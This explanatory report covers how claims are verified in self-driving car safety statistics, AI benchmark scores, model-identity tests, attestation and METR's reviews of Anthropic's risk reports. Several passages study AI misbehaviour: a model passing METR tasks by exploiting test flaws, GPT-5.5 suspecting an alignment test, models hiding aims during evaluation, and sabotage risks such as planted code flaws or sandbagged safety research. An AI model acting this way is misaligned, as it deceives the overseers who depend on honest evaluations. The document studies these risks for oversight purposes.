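Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard reports 793,000 miles of testing by its engineering fleet in eight European countries, with no collisions "due to" FSD. By the rule of three, that is compatible with one such collision every 264,000 miles, a higher rate than Tesla gives for major collisions by average American drivers. The "due to" wording also lets Tesla decide what caused each crash. EVwire explains that a larger set of European data, from about 70,000 customers between April and August 2026, should be more informative because it measures collision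 rates in everyday use.

### The federal reporting order

Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. NHTSA first ordered companies to file these reports in 2021. The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and applies if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash.

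A company has five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For driverless systems, the same deadline applies to any crash in which a vehicle needs towing. The company must report less serious driverless crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

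Until NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting rules in June 2025, companies had to report the worst crashes within one day and every driverless crash, however slight. They also had to report tow-away crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as FSD. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimated that the change would save about 12,000 hours of paperwork a year. A drop in reported crashes after June 2025 could reflect the looser rules rather than safer driving.

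The revision also opened a small gap in Waymo's injury count. Under the 2025 text, Waymo doesn't have to report a crash where, for example, another car bumps a stationary Waymo, causing $500 of damage and a sore neck that doesn't need a hospital visit. Waymo nevertheless says it must report every crash with an alleged injury. The crashes exempt from reporting probably change the injury rate very little, and they don't affect the airbag rate.

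NHTSA publishes the reports every month for anyone to download. Companies may ask it to withhold three items as confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These are some of the most useful details for working out whether the software was at fault.

Koopman says no other company redacts as much as Tesla. But companies can withhold only the three items and some personal information, so two senators overstated the problem when they asked, in a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), why NHTSA let Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. Tesla also doesn't always withhold the written account. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, about a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas.

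Raw counts from these files are easy to misread. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had a record 236 driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. But use of FSD was also growing, so the record doesn't show that the system was getting worse. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also notes that a carmaker whose vehicles send back crash data may report more crashes than one that hears about them only from customers.

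Mileage data would settle some of this, but NHTSA doesn't collect it. In May 2026, the agency declined to start, explaining in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that the order was an early warning of defects and not a way to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards. It also declined to require independent verification, which it said would delay the reports. Those choices are reasonable for finding defects, but they leave the companies' safety statistics unchecked. When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's claims, the agency referred the reporters to the FTC, which had brought no case against Tesla.

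### Checks by outsiders

Waymo's method is described in three peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, though company researchers wrote them. Waymo also publishes its mileage by area and the NHTSA report number of every crash it counts. Outsiders can therefore rerun its calculations and look for crashes it has left out, but they can't fully replicate the results because the mileage figures come from Waymo.

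Insurance claims are another source of evidence, since people who think a Waymo has hurt them or damaged their property can file one. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. It also compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars, which partly answers the objection about old vehicles. Waymo's involvement means the study wasn't fully independent, but the company doesn't control who files a claim.

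Tesla doesn't submit its statistics for peer review and keeps the underlying crash data secret, according to Reuters. Koopman points out that insurance records show nothing unusual about Teslas' losses, but those records cover all driving, with FSD on or off. In the wholly independent work on Tesla, Benedetti and Koopman could correct the comparison but couldn't test the company's collision and mileage totals.

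The blog Motorhead tried to avoid this problem by counting crashes in NHTSA's files. It found 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in the first nine months of 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier. Tesla's running total was 8.2 billion FSD miles in February and, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, 12 billion in July. At that pace, FSD covered six to seven billion miles in the nine months, or roughly seven million for each airbag crash. This estimate is very rough and relies entirely on Tesla for the mileage, but it doesn't support the blog's headline that FSD has become less safe than humans.

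Virginia's transport department told NHTSA that California requires driverless-car operators to report their mileage to state regulators. The companies still supply the figures themselves, but a false report to a regulator can lead to prosecution.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software didn't detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

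The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the report.

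One argument for dropping the one-day deadline in 2025 was that haste leads to mistakes. Haste doesn't explain Cruise's omission, because the company filed another report ten days after the crash and still didn't mention the dragging.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). That November, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if for three years the company cooperated with investigators, ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually. The employees Cruise identified as responsible had already left.

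Leaving out the dragging would not have changed Cruise's crash rate, because the collision counted as one crash with an injured pedestrian either way. The video showed what the car had done, but NHTSA doesn't include video in its public files. It publishes the written account unless the company persuades it to keep the account confidential.

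## Language models: rerunning benchmark scores and identifying the model served

A language model's benchmark score should be easier to check than Cruise's incomplete crash report, because anyone with the questions and access to the model can rerun the test. But two testers can get very different scores without either making a mistake, and the model customers use may not be the one the company tested.

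### How a test run becomes a score

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method for marking the answers. The tester puts each task into a prompt and lets the model work on it, often with tools such as a web browser. A scoring program then finds the final answer and compares it with the correct one. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. The harness is the software that manages the model's prompts, tools, memory and retries.

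Changing any of these steps can affect the score. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The overall score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43, although the model had not changed (The Decoder, 2025).

The score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time. If the tester allows five attempts and counts any success, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. This measure is misleading unless the user can easily tell which answer is right, as with a program that either runs or crashes.

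The computing budget can matter even more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of models' hacking skills, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI advises testers to describe such a score as the result for that harness and budget, not as the limit of what the model can do.

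In the same guidance, OpenAI advises testers to match the setup to the claim. They should use the strongest realistic harness and budget to find out what a model can do, and hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed to compare two models. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI has an interest in it, since the guidance also asks testers to run OpenAI's models in the company's own harness, Codex, at least as a baseline.

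A strong setup can also produce a score that is too high. The research organisation METR estimates the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the test, and without those passes the estimate fell to about six hours.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

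In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. No other model had passed 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, ran its own test. The released model solved about 10% of the problems, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*.

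OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said at the announcement that the figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could use a very large amount of computation on each problem. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou, who worked at OpenAI, later explained that the company had made the released version cheaper and more useful in general. Epoch had also updated the benchmark between the two tests, so they may not have covered the same problems.

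The non-profit ARC Prize provides better evidence on the change of model. It tested both versions on another benchmark, a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December version scored 76% with a limited computing budget and 88% with a very large one. The released o3 scored 53% at its medium setting. It failed to return seven of the 100 answers, but would have scored only 60% even if all seven had been right. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and that customers could not buy the December computing budget.

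OpenAI's 25% was therefore probably a real result, but for a system that customers never got. Anyone who remembered the number without Chen's remark would have expected too much of the deployed system.

Many people were also suspicious because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about it. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

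Outsiders can't check a promise like that. But the contract left Epoch free to publish its own tests of any model, and Epoch published one that embarrassed its funder.

### The Llama 4 version that voters liked

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, is a public leaderboard. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a contest:

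Chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second on Arena's leaderboard, but Meta released a different one, which ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

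Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The experimental version tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When Arena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the model fell from second to fifth. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

Meta told reporters that it experimented with all kinds of versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta had put "experimental" in the model's name and that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed uneven results on hosting companies that were still setting the model up. Neither point explains why Meta advertised the rating of a model that nobody could download. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI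 scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

The drop from second to 32nd makes the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder notes that many models had very close ratings and that some older systems ranked above widely used Anthropic models. The leaderboard measures visitors' preferences, which may have little to do with how well a model does a company's work.

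### Picking the best of 27

Meta had tested many models on Arena before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed two million contests among 243 models from 42 developers. They found 27 private Meta models on the site in a single month. Developers could test models privately, release the one that did best and leave the other scores unpublished.

Luck alone can inflate such a developer's best rating. Suppose all 27 models are equally good and each rating has a margin of error of ±20 points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high, enough to make a model that wins half its contests appear to win 53%. This error shrinks as visitors cast new votes. If the models really differ, the winner is better at pleasing voters and its advantage will last, but customers benefit only if the developer releases that model.

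Arena's *Our response* puts the luck bonus at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It objects that the study's much larger figure, over 100 points, came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores themselves. Arena seems to be right about the size of the bonus. But as Willison complained, its first reply avoided the main issue, that developers could hide their losing scores.

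The two sides also disagreed about which developers get the most data. Developers can learn from the prompts and votes, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of them. Arena objected that the study put the share for open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues reported two groups separately, with 8.9% for models whose developers publish everything and 29.7% for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These add up to 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is about which models count as open.

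In another experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that the researchers measured this on a separate test with 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The objection is fair, so the size of the gain on the leaderboard itself remains unknown.

Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit private testing to, for example, three models at a time. Arena promised less than that, agreeing to mark a released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. It also agreed to show which models it had retired, after the study found that 205 had been quietly dropped while Arena's official list of retired models had 47.

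### Scores and reruns in 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and some of the scores in its announcement changed within hours. Forlini compared archived copies of the page:

| Score | First version | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
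| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous model. All the FrontierMath percentages fit a test of 41 problems, on which Fable would have gone from 36 correct answers to 32 and then 34. On a test that small, a few problems can change how far ahead a new model looks.

OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points between runs and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Not all the corrections favored Astra, since two Anthropic models' scores rose on a medical benchmark. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might restore the lower figure because the higher one, like the o3 figure, came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

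OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of ARC Prize puzzles. In its own tests, ARC Prize got 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness but 63% with its standard one. Even the lower score was well above that of every other publicly available model, but a customer who uses Astra with ordinary software should expect something closer to 63%.

The hallucination rate is harder to check, because it comes from OpenAI's internal test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on Astra did not even say how many questions the test had. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the change from 4.2% to 2% and back was a correction, a different setting or a mistake.

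### Who pays the testers

Independent testers often depend on developers for model access or funding. OpenAI gave ARC Prize free use of its models for the o3 tests, and OpenAI later commissioned harder problems from Epoch AI. As of April 2026, OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026).

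Free credits are a small favour, and without them a non-profit might not be able to afford a thorough test. The risk is greater when a developer chooses and pays the organisation that judges its safety, as Evolv did with its weapons scanner. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three proposals from mid-2026. Under OpenAI's, developers would hire their own auditors. Anthropic's would have licensed evaluators, pooled funding and rules to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. A draft bill in the US Congress would have a government body license the testers. Fathom itself promotes licensed private testers, so it isn't neutral, but its objection to OpenAI's version is sound. With pooled funding, a tester at least wouldn't lose its income by failing one company's product.

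### The same question every day

Even a well-run test only measures the system on the day of the test. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

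Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claims behind the most sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules that applied in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

In an earlier trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months. In one case, most of the chatbots it asked wrongly said that an AI-generated picture from a Ryanair flight was real. Some gave the correct answer days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. The count of 39 can't be converted into an error rate because it comes without the number of answers checked.

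A chatbot's answer can change because the model generates words partly at random, because a web search found a newer page, or because the company changed the model. Full Fact sees only the answers, so it usually can't tell which one happened.

### Testing whether two models are the same

Customers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company may also not know exactly which model is answering. A host can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. Quantizing can change the model's answers, and the host may not disclose it.

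Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check from the answers alone. Their method is a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. It works like this:

1. Choose some prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the host, using the same settings.
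3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character. Call this count k.
4. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the average counts.
5. Mix the two sets of answers, split them at random and calculate the MMD again. Do this many times. If the original MMD is higher than, say, 99% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the models differ.

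The formula for step 4 is:

MMD = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q)

Here p and p′ are two answers from the trusted copy, and q and q′ are two from the host. If the models are the same, answers match across the two sources as often as they match within each source, so the MMD is close to zero.

Suppose the trusted copy answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the host's model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Let k be 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they aren't. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Two from the host's model match with probability 0.52, and one answer from each model matches with probability 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56, or 0.08. A tester who compared only the models' most likely answers would miss this difference, because both are "yes".

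In trials with known changes, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%, though it did less well when the loss of precision was slight. It nearly always detected a swap to a completely different model, but missed about a quarter of swaps between certain closely related Llama models.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine hosts in the summer of 2024. All of the services offered Meta's Llama models, and each test cost less than $1. Eleven services, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's, gave answers that differed from those of the model Meta had released. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance would explain about 0.3 such results in 31 tests.

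A fault in a host's settings can change the answers, so a failure doesn't show that the host was cheating or even that its model was worse. The size of the difference in answers was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on a coding test. A pass also doesn't show that the models are identical. Together AI disclosed that it quantized models, yet all its services passed, as did all of Azure's and Deepinfra's. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. He declared this and says the company didn't see the work before publication.

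### Newer identity tests

Later work found serious weaknesses in the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, often no better than chance. Outputs from honest hosts running the same model with different software could also differ enough to cause false alarms. A dishonest host can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model.

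*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reduces the role of chance by having the host and the checker use the same seed, the starting number that determines a model's random choices. The checker can then work out almost exactly what the model should have written. In the paper's trials, more than 98% of tokens matched, and about 300 tokens were enough to identify a heavily quantized model almost perfectly. If the host won't cooperate on a seed, a checker can have the model always choose the most likely token, but that doesn't test the random choices.

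Hosts differ in practice. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies offering Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model. Some hosts' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference when deciding which tools to use. The same paper describes a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made its models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Identity tests can therefore help an honest company find its own mistakes.

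Two methods from 2026 extend the MMD approach. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an agent chooses instead of what it writes. Gao's test assumes the models are the same unless the data show otherwise, so a checker who collects too few answers will usually report a pass. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) instead assumes the models differ by more than a set amount, and the checker needs enough data to show that they don't.

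All these comparisons need a trusted copy of the model or a trusted set of its earlier answers. Outsiders have no copy of closed models such as GPT or Claude. They can compare this month's answers with last month's and detect a change, but they can't show that either month's model was the one in the company's published tests.

### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Attestation could link a closed model to its test results without revealing the model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read or alter.

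The developer loads the encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The enclave calculates a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then runs the test, and the hardware signs a statement linking the two fingerprints to the score. The statement goes into a public log. Later, a customer can connect to another enclave, which checks that its model has the same fingerprint and signs each answer.

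The prototype ran a small Llama model, with these costs:

| Hardware | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor with as many cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor, without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The introduction gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on graphics processors with built-in enclaves to bring the enclave's cost down to about five times. A company could easily afford that for an occasional audit but might not want to pay it for every customer's request.

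The method also requires everyone to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. The enclave was too small for the full model, so the team used a quantized version. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on a graphics processor. The enclave can prove that the quantized model was made from the full-precision one, but not that the two perform equally well.

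A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, without depending on trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a mathematical commitment that fixes the model without revealing it. With each answer, the developer then supplies a proof that the committed model produced it, and anyone can verify the proof without seeing the model.

These proofs take a long time to generate. According to Gao and colleagues, proving one prediction by a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes in 2022. By 2025, the best general method that Karvonen and colleagues describe needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a language model with seven billion parameters. That is rapid progress, because the language model is far larger. At 44 minutes per token, however, a 1,000-token answer would still take a month to prove.

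### A proven score on a poor test

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can establish that a certain model got a certain score on a certain test, but not that the test was any good. If Workado had run its AI-text detector in an enclave, it could have proved the 98.3% score, but the score would still have come from academic abstracts instead of the marketing copy its customers wrote. An enclave will also sign a score inflated by having the test answers in the model's training data.

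Encrypting the benchmark questions stops the developer from tuning a model to them, just as NIST prevents tuning by keeping its photographs sealed. But the public then can't see whether the questions are sensible.

Tests based only on a model's answers may be unable to verify some safety claims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept such tests as good evidence that a model has some ability or treats groups unequally. But they argue that the tests can't prove that a model has no hidden aim, because a model that conceals its aim during the test gives the same answers as one that has none.

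Some evidence suggests that models notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that in 52% of those cases its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison cases.

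Seth and Sankarapu also want testers to examine the model's internal calculations. In one study they cite, simple detectors trained on those calculations caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 9% of the flagged answers would be deceptive, so a person would still have to review them. Outsiders can run such a detector only if they have access to the model's internal calculations, which current laws don't guarantee.

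## Outside reviewers inside AI companies: METR and Anthropic

AI companies have often promised to let outsiders examine their models. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR far more access than usual. METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic had the right to make redactions, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

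### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that independent experts would do part of the safety testing of new models before release, and other companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept this promise and others made with it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. The researchers could give credit only for what a company had made public, so a company with a low score may have broken its promises or kept them without disclosing it.

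At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing the risks of their models. A company could keep that promise by saying that none were. The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they would manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores measure the quality of the plans, not whether the companies followed them.

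In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would report incidents, examine how the company trained its models and check whether it followed its safety commitments. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

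### METR's first three reviews

By then, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety arguments for about a year. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that a model acting on its own might contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by planting a hidden flaw in the company's code or secretly doing poor work on safety research. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low for its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models.

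METR read the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests. It also interviewed key employees. Early on, it sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of facts that the safety argument depended on and asked the company to confirm them. A checklist like this is useful because the company has to make definite statements, but METR had to take many of the answers on trust and couldn't publish them.

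METR agreed that the risk was low. It judged Anthropic's redactions small, clearly marked and justified, because the missing details could have helped competitors or people seeking to misuse the models. The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor, though some of those were new.

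In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again gave it the unredacted version. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. Its main worry was that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR had also noticed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own tests missed, which suggested there could be more.

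The third review, in May 2026, was the harshest. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Finally, it had considered only the full automation of research, although AI could speed up research enough to be dangerous before automating all of it.

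METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

In both the March and May reviews, METR based some of its confidence on Opus 4.6 already being in public use. Reviewers can't do this for a model that only the company's employees can use. If such a model is helping to build its successor, outsiders may have no public record to go on and depend even more on what the company shows them.

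METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions of both Anthropic reports, and advised people to read its review of the original. This was good practice because a reader who saw only the corrected version might not realise how weak the first one had been.

### The November 2026 assessment

For its November assessment, METR tried to find out for itself how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, rather than judging an argument that Anthropic had written.

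METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list, which also includes measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

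The access was deeper than METR had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but never tried those models itself, and had not asked to. METR therefore analysed Anthropic's measurements without replicating them.

The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Unreleased models have no launch date, so METR used the day each became available to most Anthropic employees. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast in the later period.

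METR also tried other ways of doing the analysis:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range from alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty produced a much wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

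METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR considered the index along with everything else it had seen, including evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. That range is the team's judgment, not a statistical calculation, though Mowshowitz labels it a "CI", or confidence interval.

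"Well-specified tasks" have clear instructions and answers that someone can mark. An AI that gets better at them may not improve as quickly at deciding which experiment is worth running.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and the causes simply add up, an 80% share means that without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

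In interviews with METR, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

In informal polls on Slack, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Such a speedup is also compatible with a doubling of overall progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for it to run. METR had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, so it was right not to give this one much weight.

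Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding may matter more than the estimate of the current pace, but it is harder to check because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

Outsiders could still check part of the work, because METR published a graph of the index scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with other trend lines. In one version, which left out Anthropic's Sonnet models, the data fitted a trend line well that jumped when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. The long-term trend still accelerates in this version, but by less than METR's factor of 1.9.

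The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more convincing than a single jump. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a one-off improvement and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. According to Mowshowitz, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Even after the redactions, METR's access therefore gave the public some evidence it would not otherwise have had.

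### What Anthropic said in August

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that this factor is relative to how fast the work would go without AI. METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent progress with its past progress, so the two figures measure different things.

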